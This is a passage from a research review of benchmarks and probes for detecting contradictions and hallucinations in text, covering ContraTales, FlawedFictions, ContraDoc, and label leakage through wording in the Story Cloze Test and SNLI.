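Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a story of 100 tokens and 40% to the first five tokens of the ending. The average attention per token is 0.006 for the story and 0.08 for the ending, so the ratio is about 0.07. If the head gave every token the same weight, the ratio would be 0.5. The first output token has no earlier output tokens to average, and *LEMON* (2026), which describes the same features, sets A(new) to 0 there. The detector averages each head's ratio over the passage under test and passes the averages to a logistic regression. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the model that Chuang and colleagues studied, has 1,024 heads, so each passage has 1,024 features.

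They trained and tested the detector on errors that this model made while summarising news and answering questions. GPT-4o marked the faulty passages. The detector's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on new examples of the task it was trained on and 0.82 to 0.85 on the other task.

The original idea concerned a model's attention while writing, but O'Neill and colleagues measured an observer model's attention while it processed endings that another model had written. This difference can't fully explain the poor result, because the observer had not written the news sentences either.

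A more likely explanation is that the ratio averages attention over the whole story, while only one sentence in seven to ten contains the constraint. A head that concentrates on that sentence can have the same ratio as one that spreads its attention evenly, even though only the first would point to the relevant fact.

The train/test split may also have contributed. If one ending of a story was in the training data and the other in the test data, a detector with many features could partly memorise the story with its label, and then tend to give the other ending the same label, which would be wrong. The paper doesn't say whether the two endings were kept together.

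### What the internal signals responded to

In a separate analysis, O'Neill and colleagues looked at which features were most useful on each kind of data. They computed word novelty and embedding similarity from the texts and took measures of uncertainty and attention from Gemma-2-27B. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on these features and ranked them by how much each one helped the trees separate the labels.

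Embedding similarity ranked near the top for news and stayed important on ContraTales. Trigram novelty and the number of new entities fell in the ranking, while attention from the ending to the most-attended part of the story rose sharply. This rise fits the explanation for the failure of Lookback Lens, since a feature based on one part of the story does not dilute the constraint with the surrounding text.

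The ranking is weak evidence, though. The appendix refers to "clinical entities" and a "transcript", which would suit medical notes better than stories. It gives a total of 35 features, but the groups in its table add up to 29. A ranking of this kind also shows only which features a classifier used, not whether they helped it find contradictions. Embedding similarity may have been useful because one kind of ending stayed closer to the story's topic. In the printed items about Laura and about Daniel, who can't swim, the consistent endings repeat a noun from the story ("lobby" and "pool"), and the contradictory endings repeat none.

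They also estimated how much each component of Gemma-2-9B contributed to the probe's score. The method, gradient-times-activation, multiplies a component's output by how sensitive the score is to that output. For a probe on layer 10, the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, raised the score in layers 7 and 8 and lowered it in layer 9. This pattern was the same on the two news datasets and on ContraTales. Attention heads had no consistent effect.

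O'Neill and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared mechanism. But they averaged over the 100 highest-scoring examples in each dataset and did not compare them with low-scoring ones. The pattern might be how the model's activations produce a high score on this probe, whatever the text.

Another experiment suggests that the probe responds at least partly to repetition. The probe scored a million passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. The highest-scoring passages had nothing obvious in common, but the lowest-scoring ones consistently contained repeated text, often a whole sentence copied word for word.

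They then added the probe's direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B while it summarised news. Steering strongly towards "hallucinated" raised the hallucination rate to 86%, as judged by GPT-4.1, and kept the repetition rate below 5%. Steering strongly the other way gave a hallucination rate of 35% and a repetition rate of 84%. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the direction has a causal role in hallucination. The results would look much the same if the direction ran from repeated to new material, because a summary that keeps repeating itself has less room for invented facts. Neither experiment used ContraTales stories, so the probe trained on those may behave differently. The possibility that the probe detects novelty still matters, because a contradiction test is supposed to separate detecting novelty from comparing meanings.

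### Could the endings give away the label?

O'Neill and colleagues accept that language models may leave recognisable patterns in errors they write on request, and that these patterns may have raised the news scores. They argue that ContraTales eases the concern because its contradictions are "arguably less susceptible to specific generation artifacts". But o4-mini wrote the ContraTales endings on request too. To support the argument, they would need to show that the wording of an ending doesn't predict its label.

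The probe can use the ending's wording because the activation at the full stop reflects the ending as well as the story. An ending-only baseline would check for this directly, but the paper reports none. Its simpler detectors can't replace that baseline because they all compare the ending with the story.

In each printed example, the constraint is something the character lacks or must avoid: hair, peanuts, swimming or a smartphone. The consistent ending shows the character working around it. Jack visits a barber for scalp oil, Sarah refuses a sandwich, Daniel watches swimmers from a bench, and Laura looks up an address in a lobby directory. The examples give a reason to worry because, in the contradictory endings, the characters do what most people would do in the same place. They get a haircut, eat the sandwich, swim laps and send a text.

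A classifier that never saw the stories might therefore learn to associate refusals and odd errands with consistent endings. People rarely go to a barber for scalp oil, so that sentence is a clue even without the information that Jack is bald. Four examples are too few to show how common this is across the dataset, and o4-mini may have used other kinds of constraint elsewhere.

There is some evidence on the other side. The instructions asked for endings of similar structure, and the two endings about Sarah differ by a single verb. The largest observer also did best, as one would expect if the task required understanding the story, but a larger model might also be better at picking up subtle differences in wording.

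Other studies of probes have checked for shortcut cues. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that uses text embeddings. If that classifier scores highly on a dataset, surface differences in the text may explain the probes' success. Rathmayr and colleagues checked whether answer length could explain their results. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, but their probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared answers of similar length. Either check would be easy to run on ContraTales.

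A separate weakness is that the constraint is always in the first sentence, so a detector can ignore everything between that sentence and the ending. In an ordinary document, the relevant fact could be anywhere, and the detector has to find it. ContraTales does test whether a model can connect two distant sentences, but a probe trained on it may depend on this layout. Moving the constraint to a random place in each test story, without retraining the probe, would show how much the probe depends on it.

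### The gain from fine-tuning

The highest reported F1 on ContraTales, 0.89, came from Gemma-2-9B after further training. O'Neill and colleagues trained three observers to predict the text of 1,000 correct ContraTales completions, going through the data twice, and then fitted new probes with the original labels. Gemma-2-9B started at an F1 of 0.75 and gained 0.14. The gain was larger for Gemma-2-2B, at 0.17, and smaller for GPT-2-small, at 0.10. Jayasekara and colleagues note that the observer was frozen in the other experiments.

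They call the method unsupervised because it needs no new hallucination labels, but it does require knowing which endings are correct in order to leave out the contradictions. They think training on coherent stories sharpened the observer's internal distinction between supported and unsupported statements.

The observer may instead have learned the style of correct endings. If consistent endings tend to contain refusals and workarounds, a model trained on 1,000 of them will assign such sentences higher probability. Its activations could then differ between familiar and unfamiliar endings, and the new probe could use that difference without checking the constraint. The gain for GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, makes this explanation worth considering.

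The fine-tuning data may also have overlapped with the test data. The paper describes the test fold as unseen, but it doesn't say whether the observer's training left out the correct endings in that fold. The extent of any overlap depends on the dataset's size, which is unclear. If ContraTales has 2,000 endings and half are consistent, the 1,000 correct completions used for fine-tuning are all of the correct endings, including those in the test fold. If it has 2,000 stories, they are half of the correct endings and probably include some from the test fold, unless those were removed. In either case, the probe could partly be separating text the observer was trained on from text it wasn't.

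None of this has been tested. A cleaner experiment would keep every test story out of the fine-tuning and compare three versions of the training text: openings without endings, openings with correct endings, and openings with contradictory endings. If the contradictory endings helped as much as the correct ones, practice on coherent stories could not be the explanation.

### Stated limitations and later work

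O'Neill and colleagues say their main limitation is that they relied on errors that language models wrote on request. A detector may learn patterns that do not occur in ordinary output, so its scores could be too high. They describe ContraTales as a specific, structured type of inconsistency and call for tests on a wider range of natural, human-verified errors. They also note that running an observer takes much more computation than counting words. Jayasekara and colleagues add that their probe still misses some subtle contradictions and that they have studied only contradictions within a single sentence. They list reasoning over several steps and gaps in world knowledge as unsolved.

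O'Neill and colleagues presented the work as a poster at an ICML 2025 interpretability workshop, where review is usually lighter than at the main conference. They announced the release of ContraTales, but their paper gives no address for the data, and a copy of their Hugging Face page lists no linked dataset. Without the full set of endings, other researchers can't run the missing baseline or count the doubtful labels.

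Rathmayr and colleagues have since used the observer idea, apparently independently, as they write that they know of no earlier detector that probes a separate model. They evaluated their probes on RAGTruth and HaluEval, not ContraTales. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth, which supports the general method, but the results do not show how much of the ContraTales score came from comparing the ending with the story.

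## Inserting contradictions into existing stories and documents

A benchmark builder can edit a contradiction into a text that a person wrote, instead of asking a model to invent a story. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) did this with fairy tales, myths and other old stories in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, sets a harder task than ContraTales, where each item ends with the sentence under test. In FlawedFictions, the detector has to read a whole story and decide whether any part of it contradicts any other. The early part of the story serves as the source and a few later sentences are the statements, but nothing marks those sentences.

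### What counts as a continuity error

FlawedFictions covers only one kind of plot hole, the continuity error, in which a story contradicts something it has already established. In a well-known example, Dr Watson's war wound is in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his knee in the next. FlawedFictions leaves out other kinds of plot hole, such as unresolved storylines and historical anachronisms.

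Sclar and colleagues define the error formally. Let F be the set of propositions that are true in a story. A proposition φ in F is a continuity error if the other propositions imply that φ is false:

F \ {φ} ⇒ ¬φ

The left side is F without φ. If one proposition places Watson's only wound in his arm and another places it in his knee, the story without the knee proposition still contradicts it. The same is true of the arm proposition, so both meet the definition. FlawedFictions treats the later one as the error because that is where the edit is.

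Taken literally, the definition is far too broad, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement. A story with both wounds would therefore also imply that Holmes does not live on Baker Street, and every proposition in it would count as a continuity error. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with contradictory stories and cite philosophical work on how to avoid it. The flaw has little effect on the benchmark because readers don't reason this way about a misplaced wound.

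A second version of the definition adds what readers believe:

F \ {φ} together with B(F \ {φ}) ⇒ ¬φ

B stands for the reader's beliefs that also hold in the story, and it plays the same role as the background knowledge K in the bakery example. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters investigate his last word. The contradiction depends on the unstated belief that nobody hears the last words of a person who dies alone.

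Some beliefs about the real world don't carry over into fiction. Under the philosopher David Lewis's test, a belief carries over if some world where the story is fact and the belief is true differs less from the reader's own world than any world where the story is fact and the belief is false. Nothing in the Holmes stories suggests a rearranged London, so Baker Street is still nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. In a fairy tale full of talking animals, the belief that horses can't talk doesn't carry over.

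### From an old tale to a flawed one

Sclar and colleagues collected stories of up to about 1,200 words from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. Each story then went through six steps:

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts, which introduce the characters and setting, develop the conflict and resolve it.
2. GPT-4o lists the facts that act one establishes and rates their importance to the later acts from 1 to 4. Only facts rated 2 or 3 stay in, since negating a trivial fact may change nothing and negating a central one can turn the story into nonsense.
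3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false. It also adjusts related details, so a character who changes nationality may get a new name.
4. The researchers join the original act one to the rewritten acts two and three.
5. They discard stories with more than five changes, or with no change in one of the later acts. GPT-4o then sees the joined story with the changed lines marked and judges whether those lines create a continuity error. The story survives if at least four out of five answers are yes.
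6. At least three annotators read the story along with the proposed error and GPT-4o's explanation of it. The story enters the benchmark if a majority accept the error.

In one finished item, some girls give the narrator a meal and leave, and he "did not see them again". But in the edited acts, the girls stay close to him when two men carry in a corpse, and later follow him out into the night. In another item, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon, but by the end of the story they are walking through morning mist under blooming branches.

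A third item is less convincing. Act one describes Sir Launcelot as gentle and glad of other knights' fame, while the edited ending blames rivalries at court partly on his aloofness and pursuit of personal glory. But the ending is set many years later, and he could have changed by then. The edit also introduces rivalries that the opening never mentions, and FlawedFictions has no rule against adding a new detail along with the contradiction.

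The annotators accepted about 70% of roughly 300 edited stories. The benchmark has 207 of the accepted stories and 207 unedited originals, averaging 731 words. A second set, FlawedFictionsLong, has 97 flawed and 103 original fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words. Because long stories are tiring to check, paid annotators checked only a third of them, and the paper's lead author checked the rest.

The 70% rate applies only to stories that had already passed the model filter. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) had a language model corrupt answers from a science forum by negating a claim or swapping a term, such as "RNA" for "DNA". Human reviewers accepted 58% of the negations and 57% of the swaps. ReFACT tests scientific facts rather than consistency with a source, but its acceptance rates also suggest that a builder who skips human checking will keep many bad items.

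### Scoring the location as well as the verdict

A model can answer "yes, there is an error" for the wrong reason. FlawedFictions therefore has a second task, two-way localisation, in which the model has to quote the sentences that contain the error and the sentences that they contradict. For a flawed story, the model gets 1 point if each of its two lists includes at least one correct sentence. For an original story, it gets 1 point if it reports no error. Any other answer gets 0.

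On a balanced set, the average is:

localisation score = (L + C) / 2

L is the share of flawed stories in which the model correctly locates the error, and C is the share of original stories that it judges error-free. A program that always answers "no error" has an L of 0 and a C of 1, so it scores 0.50.

In the table of main results, "flagged" is the share of flawed stories that the detector calls flawed, and "located" is L. The verifier is a second call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checks each error the first call proposes and can request another attempt.

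| Detector | Accuracy | Flagged | Located | Localisation score | Accuracy, long set | Localisation score, long set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Entailment model | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
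| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.64 | – | 0.68 | – | – |

OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reach almost the same localisation score in very different ways. Claude located 64% of the errors and cleared about 69% of the originals, while o1 located only 32% of the errors and got most of its score by clearing about 98% of the originals. It is therefore better to look at L and C separately when judging whether a model can find contradictions.

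The human readers, nine English undergraduates, judged 50 stories, with three answers per story. They were right in 84% of the cases where they reported an error, but they missed 36% of the errors, usually by overlooking a detail. With only 50 stories, their accuracy could easily be off by ten points in either direction, so the claim that Claude "matches human performance" is only approximate.

The entailment model failed for a different reason. It compared every sentence with every other and flagged the story if it classified any pair as contradictory. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs. If the model wrongly flagged just one pair in 500, independently each time, it would flag about 96% of flawless stories. It actually flagged about 94%. Training on natural language inference data also leads such a model to treat both sentences as descriptions of the same scene, but two sentences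 in a story may describe different days, so a character can sleep in one and ride in the other without creating a plot hole.

### Longer stories, more reasoning and newer models

Within the main set, all 14 models that Sclar and colleagues examined had slightly lower localisation scores on longer stories. The correlations between length and score were weak, from −0.03 to −0.20. Scores dropped much more on the long set, where most models did about as well as guessing.

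Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on the long stories mainly because it raised more false alarms. It still flagged 77% of the flawed long stories, but it also flagged about 64% of the originals, up from 31% in the main set. A longer story gives a model more chances to mistake a bluff, a miscounted character or a piece of magic for a contradiction. But the two sets differ in more than length. The long set consists entirely of fairy tales, and one person checked most of its labels.

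More reasoning didn't reliably help. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high increased its reasoning from fewer than 1,000 tokens per story to more than 5,000. Its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but its localisation score fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because it flagged many more stories, often in the wrong place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did improve with extended thinking, from 0.55 to 0.66.

All these models are from early 2025 or before. In December 2025, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata) still described FlawedFictions as a task on which models start only slightly above chance. It gave the same scores as the original results, 53% for Qwen2.5-32B and 63% for o3-mini. Scores for the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do.

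### Signs of editing

Every flawed story in FlawedFictions contains sentences that GPT-4-turbo wrote, while the originals contain none. A detector could therefore label a story correctly by noticing modern machine prose in an old tale, without following the plot.

The printed items suggest that the edited lines would often be easy to spot by their style. The narrator who meets the corpse is an Irish storyteller who says things like "Never a one", but in the edited lines the girls follow him out with "their faces filled with concern". The Launcelot story imitates medieval romance, but it contains a clause calling his role "a testament to his unmatched skills". That clause doesn't create the contradiction and looks like a by-product of the rewriting, but a detector could still learn from it.

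Memory is another possible cue. Language models have probably seen many Project Gutenberg stories in training, and a model that remembers the original could notice that the text has changed. Sclar and colleagues recognised both this cue and the imbalance in editing, and in an appendix they describe two other kinds of flawless story that also contain model edits.

Counterfactual negatives are the complete rewritten stories from step 3. They contain the negated fact throughout, so they should be consistent. In the October example, the whole story would take place on a spring morning. Resolved negatives start from a flawed story, and GPT-4o adds an explanation that removes the contradiction. It might add that the girls came back.

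GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with counterfactual negatives as with the originals. This is good evidence that they were not relying on signs of editing, because they would otherwise have flagged the edited but consistent stories. Both did much worse with resolved negatives, which include an explanation meant to resolve the error. They may have spotted the apparent contradiction and ignored the explanation, or the explanation may have failed. Nobody verified either set by hand. Annotators can check a proposed error quickly, but they would have to compare all the parts of a story to confirm that it has no errors. The main benchmark therefore keeps the originals, and the alternative sets are separate releases.

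Some of the original stories also contain plot holes. When models flagged an original, Sclar and colleagues asked annotators whether the proposed error was real. The annotators accepted 8 of the 37 errors proposed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of the 17 proposed by o3-mini. The final scores exclude these stories, but the annotators did not do this check for originals that no model flagged.

Sclar and colleagues also argue that models can't be using signs of editing because the models raise so many false alarms. This is less persuasive, since a model might use a cue some of the time and still make mistakes. The argument also doesn't fit o1, which was right in 93% to 96% of the cases it flagged. The test with alternative negatives didn't include o1.

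Wang and colleagues' results indirectly support the view that untrained judges miss these signs. They showed models the original and the corrupted answer side by side, which should have made the task easier if the edits stood out. Instead, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.67 on single answers to 0.60 on pairs.

A trained detector can learn to connect clumsy modern phrasing with plot holes, whereas a model that has never seen the labels has no basis for doing so. Gurung and colleagues trained a model on FlawedFictions by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict earns the same reward whether the model found the contradiction or only recognised an edited story. They report gains from training, but some of the gain on plot holes could come from spotting edits. A linear probe trained on FlawedFictions would raise the same doubt.

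The counterfactual negatives would remove much of this cue. A flawed story and its counterfactual version have identical second and third acts, so a detector that reads only those acts can't tell them apart. But act one is then original in every flawed story and rewritten in every flawless one, so signs of editing there would point to "flawless". A footnote in the paper mentions that joining a rewritten first act to the original later acts also makes a flawed story. If a set included both kinds of flawed story, along with the originals and the counterfactual versions, every version of every act would appear equally often in flawed and flawless stories.

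### ContraDoc's eight types

ContraDoc, which Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar published in 2024, applies the same idea to news articles and Wikipedia pages as well as stories. It has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without. Each contradictory document has exactly one inconsistent sentence, which was added to the text in 178 documents and replaced an original sentence in the other 271. One document describes a novel framed as the result of a promise to a dying man, but a later sentence attributes the novel to a bet between two friends.

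Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the eight types of contradiction, with examples, in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. The table shortens their examples.

| Type | One sentence | Conflicting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Zully donated her kidney. | Zully never donated her kidney. |
| Numeric | All the donors are between 20 and 45. | Lisa, a donor, is 70. |
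| Content | Zully gave her kidney to a stranger. | She gave it to a close friend. |
| Perspective | The doctor called the project a breakthrough. | The doctor said it had no impact. |
| Emotion | The rescuers searched worriedly. | The rescuers searched happily. |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married. | Jane is Tom's sister. |
| Factual | The road T51 is in New York. | The road T51 is in California. |
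| Causal | I slam the door. | After that, the door opens. |

Some of these conflicts are weak, because a doctor can change his mind about a project and a slammed door can bounce open. The factual type is also ambiguous. Its definition refers to disagreement with knowledge of the outside world, which would not contradict the source, but the example contains two incompatible sentences.

### How much of the evidence a model finds

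Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each document contradicts itself and told it to quote the conflicting sentences. Its accuracy was 68%, and it flagged 76% of the contradictory documents but also 40% of the others. When they asked it to review its first answer, its accuracy rose to 77%, and it flagged 67% of the contradictory documents and 14% of the others.

They scored the quotations in three ways. If E is the set of inconsistent sentences in a document and Q is the set that the model quotes:

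- hit = 1 if Q contains all of E, and otherwise 0
- precision = (sentences in both E and Q) / (sentences in Q)
- recall = (sentences in both E and Q) / (sentences in E)

A model that quoted the whole document would always score a hit, but its precision would be close to zero. Measuring precision therefore penalises this strategy, which would also work on the FlawedFictions localisation task.

To test detectors on documents with more than one error, Tan and colleagues built ContraDocPaired. They joined contradictory ContraDoc documents in pairs, matching the longest with the shortest, and got 224 documents with two inconsistent sentences each. They left the 442 consistent documents unpaired.

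A method called redact-and-retry was also tested. The model quotes some evidence, a program deletes those sentences, and the model looks again until it finds nothing more. A final call can then filter the list. The table shows GPT-4o's scores averaged over all contradictory documents, with 0 for those it failed to flag.

| Dataset and method | Hit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraDoc, one prompt | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
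| ContraDoc, redact-and-retry with filter | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| ContraDocPaired, one prompt | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| ContraDocPaired, redact-and-retry | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| ContraDocPaired, redact-and-retry with filter | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The precision figures look worse than they are, because even a perfect answer has a precision of only 0.5. The prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other, so a perfect answer for a ContraDoc document quotes two sentences. E contains only one of them and leaves out the sentence it contradicts.

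When prompted once, GPT-4o never quoted both inconsistent sentences in a paired document. It quoted about two sentences on average, which suggests that it stopped after reporting one conflict. Redact-and-retry found both in 35% of documents, but the final filter then removed a third of the correct sentences.

The yes/no results on ContraDocPaired mean little, because a detector could do well by counting sentences. The contradictory documents are joined pairs averaging 76 sentences, while the consistent ones are single documents averaging 36.5. The joined documents also usually change subject partway through, unlike the single ones. GPT-4o's accuracy with one prompt was 0.68, but always answering "no" would score 0.66. Joining consistent documents in pairs as well would fix both problems. ContraDoc itself doesn't have the length problem, since its two classes average 38.1 and 36.8 sentences.

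### Added sentences are easier to catch than replaced ones

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues ran newer judges, including their own decision models, on ContraDoc. The table gives results for four of them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of contradictory documents caught and the share of consistent documents cleared.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False alarms | Caught, sentence added | Caught, sentence replaced |
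|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 77.7% | 13% | 93% | 53% |
| pplx | 75.0% | 5% | 91% | 32% |
| jev | 68.5% | 14% | 84% | 29% |
| gpt-6-luna | 68.2% | 8% | 73% | 25% |

Two other decision models, clef and d1, almost never raised a false alarm but missed 73% and 81% of the contradictions.

The difference between added and replaced sentences is larger than the difference between any two judges. An added sentence leaves all the original facts in place and may sit right next to the sentence it contradicts. A replacement sentence has to contradict some other part of the document. That contradiction may be indirect, and if the document stated the original fact only once, there may be no contradiction at all.

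An added sentence might also stand out because it interrupts the text or repeats its topic. To test this, a builder could add non-contradictory sentences to the consistent documents. If the judges began to flag those sentences, they would have been reacting to the interruption or repetition rather than to a contradiction.

Detection also varied by type of contradiction. The judge gpt-6-sol caught 90% of negations and changed numbers, 71% of content and factual contradictions, and 40% of those about opinions or emotions. This order matches the division between easy and hard contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues proposed in 2008. But the opinion and emotion group has only 58 items, and its examples are also the most debatable. Liu and colleagues don't break down the results for each type by editing method. If most of the negations were additions, that alone could make them look easy.

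Newer models have made little difference to the overall score. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 76% when reviewing its own answers, and gpt-6-sol, two model generations later, had 78%. The prompts differed, and Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict with no explanation, so these results don't show that progress has stopped. They do suggest that someone should check the replaced-sentence items that every judge misses, in case the labels are wrong.

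### Editing compared with writing from scratch

Editing existing texts makes it much easier to get long, varied sources. The builder can start from any article or story, whereas the ContraTales stories are short and all share one layout. In an existing text, the relevant fact also sits among other facts that the writer had a reason to include, which is closer to the conditions in which people use detectors.

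Editing an existing story gives less control than inventing one. A writer who invents the story can make sure that exactly one fact matters and that the two endings are alike, while an editor has to work around everything else in the text. The rewriting in FlawedFictions can change up to five places, so one story may contain three separate clues to its error, as the October story does, while another has only one. The choice of editing model also affects difficulty. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, reports that errors by GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 may have written subtler errors, or a stricter filter may have removed more of its easy ones.

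Human checking makes editing more expensive. Sclar and colleagues paid annotators about $6,500 to check roughly 350 stories, or around $19 each. They also had to screen applicants with examples that ChatGPT gets wrong, to catch people who would let it do the work. The ContraTales paper describes no human checking, so its items were cheaper, but stories written from scratch need checking too. They cost less to check mainly because they are short.

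The two methods also tend to leak the label in different ways. In ContraTales, one model wrote both the consistent and the contradictory endings, so authorship can't reveal the label, but what the characters do might. In an edited benchmark, differences between the editor's prose and the original author's can reveal it. Adding an edited but consistent version of each text would address that leak directly. ContraTales already has the equivalent in its consistent endings, but the characters' actions could still reveal the label.

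## How wording gives away the label

A benchmark can leak its labels even when one writer produced every statement in it. A true statement can simply restate part of the text in vaguer terms, but a false one has to conflict with the text. Anyone with hundreds of false statements to write will settle on a few quick ways of creating that conflict, such as adding "nobody" or saying the characters are asleep. A baseline that sees only the statements can learn to predict the labels from these habits.

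A simple measure of how much a word gives away is the share of the statements containing it that have a particular label:

p(label | word) = (statements with that label that contain the word) / (all statements that contain the word)

Suppose that 50 statements in a balanced set of bakery stories contain "together" and that 45 of them are contradictions. The proportion of contradictions is 0.9, whereas it would be near 0.5 for a word unrelated to the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used this measure in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* to look for what they call "give-away" words. Such a word matters much only if it is also common, because a word that occurs in five statements can reveal only five labels.

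### Right and wrong endings to the same story

The Story Cloze Test (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016, *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*) has the same basic design as ContraTales, but people wrote it. Each item gives the first four sentences of an everyday story and two endings, and the task is to choose the right ending. In one story, Karen happily agrees to go to a concert with her new roommate, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate". Wrong endings did not have to contradict the story. In one of them, a man who has gotten down on one knee at a carnival wipes mud off his boot.

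Mostafazadeh and colleagues took precautions against easy cues. The same worker wrote both endings to a story, so differences between writers could not reveal the label. Each ending had to include a character from the story and make sense on its own. Three other workers then rated the story with each ending, and only 3,742 of the 13,500 stories passed. Nine simple methods did little better than guessing, and the best scored 58.5%. One ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event had more search-engine hits, which was right 52% of the time. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that a model would need "some level of deeper story understanding" to do well.

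None of the nine methods had trained on wrong endings that people wrote for the purpose. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a logistic regression on 3,366 labelled endings without their stories. It used three kinds of feature:

- the number of words in the ending
- sequences of one to five words, with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech
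- sequences of four characters

The classifier labelled 64.5% of single endings correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On the actual task, which is to choose between two endings, it was right 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 points below the best published system. Choosing is easier because the classifier only has to rank the two endings. The 72.4% is therefore comparable to an AUROC of 0.72, except that AUROC also compares endings from different stories.

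Schwartz and colleagues found small differences that would each help a classifier little but together helped it a good deal. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and", and they ended with a past-tense verb more often. Wrong endings more often started with a name, ended with a noun or included negative words such as "hates".

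The classifier could even tell a story's original ending from a right ending that someone else had added later, with 68.5% accuracy. The original endings were longer, at 11 words on average, and had more exclamation marks. The classifier was 75.6% accurate at telling original endings from wrong ones. In benchmarks that compare original texts with edited ones, such as FlawedFictions, a detector might also be able to tell the two apart by their style.

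Content gave away the answer too. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, trained a small neural network on sentence embeddings of the endings alone and got 72.6%. Adding the sentence before the ending raised the score to 76.5%, but adding the whole story lowered it to 71.6%. They also report an experiment by other researchers in which a person who had not seen the stories picked the right ending 78% of the time. In one of their sample items, a reader who knows that everyday stories tend to end well would choose "Bob had a great time" over "Bob stopped talking to those friends".

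Schwartz and colleagues think better instructions for writers might help. COPA's writers had to be brief and avoid names and slang, and the style classifier scored only 53.2% on COPA, an older test of cause and effect. It is unclear from the description whether Schwartz and colleagues retrained the classifier on COPA. If they didn't, the score shows only that COPA's writers did not share the particular habits of the Story Cloze writers. A later version of the Story Cloze Test was an attempt to remove the cues from the endings themselves.

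### "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat"

In 2018, two teams found that the wording of captions in SNLI often gives away whether they are labelled true, possible or false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on single words and word pairs from the written captions (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). It chose the correct label 67% of the time, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI, it scored 52% to 54%, against 35%. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network and got similar results, 69% on SNLI and 55% on MultiNLI.

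The words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI included "nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty", which can all deny that someone is there. Three of Poliak and colleagues' top ten were forms of "sleep". Most of the captions describe photos of people doing something, so saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any of them. "Cat" was also on the list, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

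The five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of SNLI contradictions each appeared in at most 3.2% of those contradictions. The classifier's success came from many small cues, so deleting the worst few words would not have fixed the dataset.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets. Their statement-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets in which people had written statements to fit a label. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, the classifier gave every item the most common label. These results support the idea that writing to a label causes much of the leak. It is not the only cause, since the classifier also did well on a dataset that a program had generated from templates.

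Models that read both captions also seem to have used the cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items their statement-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three ordinary inference models scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. Some of the difference may come from items that are hard for other reasons, but training on data with these cues rewards a model for using them.

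### Language models repeat themselves more than people do

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, later ran a similar test on statements written by language models. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B a third of SNLI's training captions and the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote 133,629 statements for training, divided equally among the three labels. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the labels from the statements alone.

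The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers. Each row is a set of test statements, and the last four columns show whose statements the classifier had trained on. Guessing would be about 33% accurate. The "label correct" column gives the share of 300 labels that Proebsting and Poliak agreed with after reading both texts.

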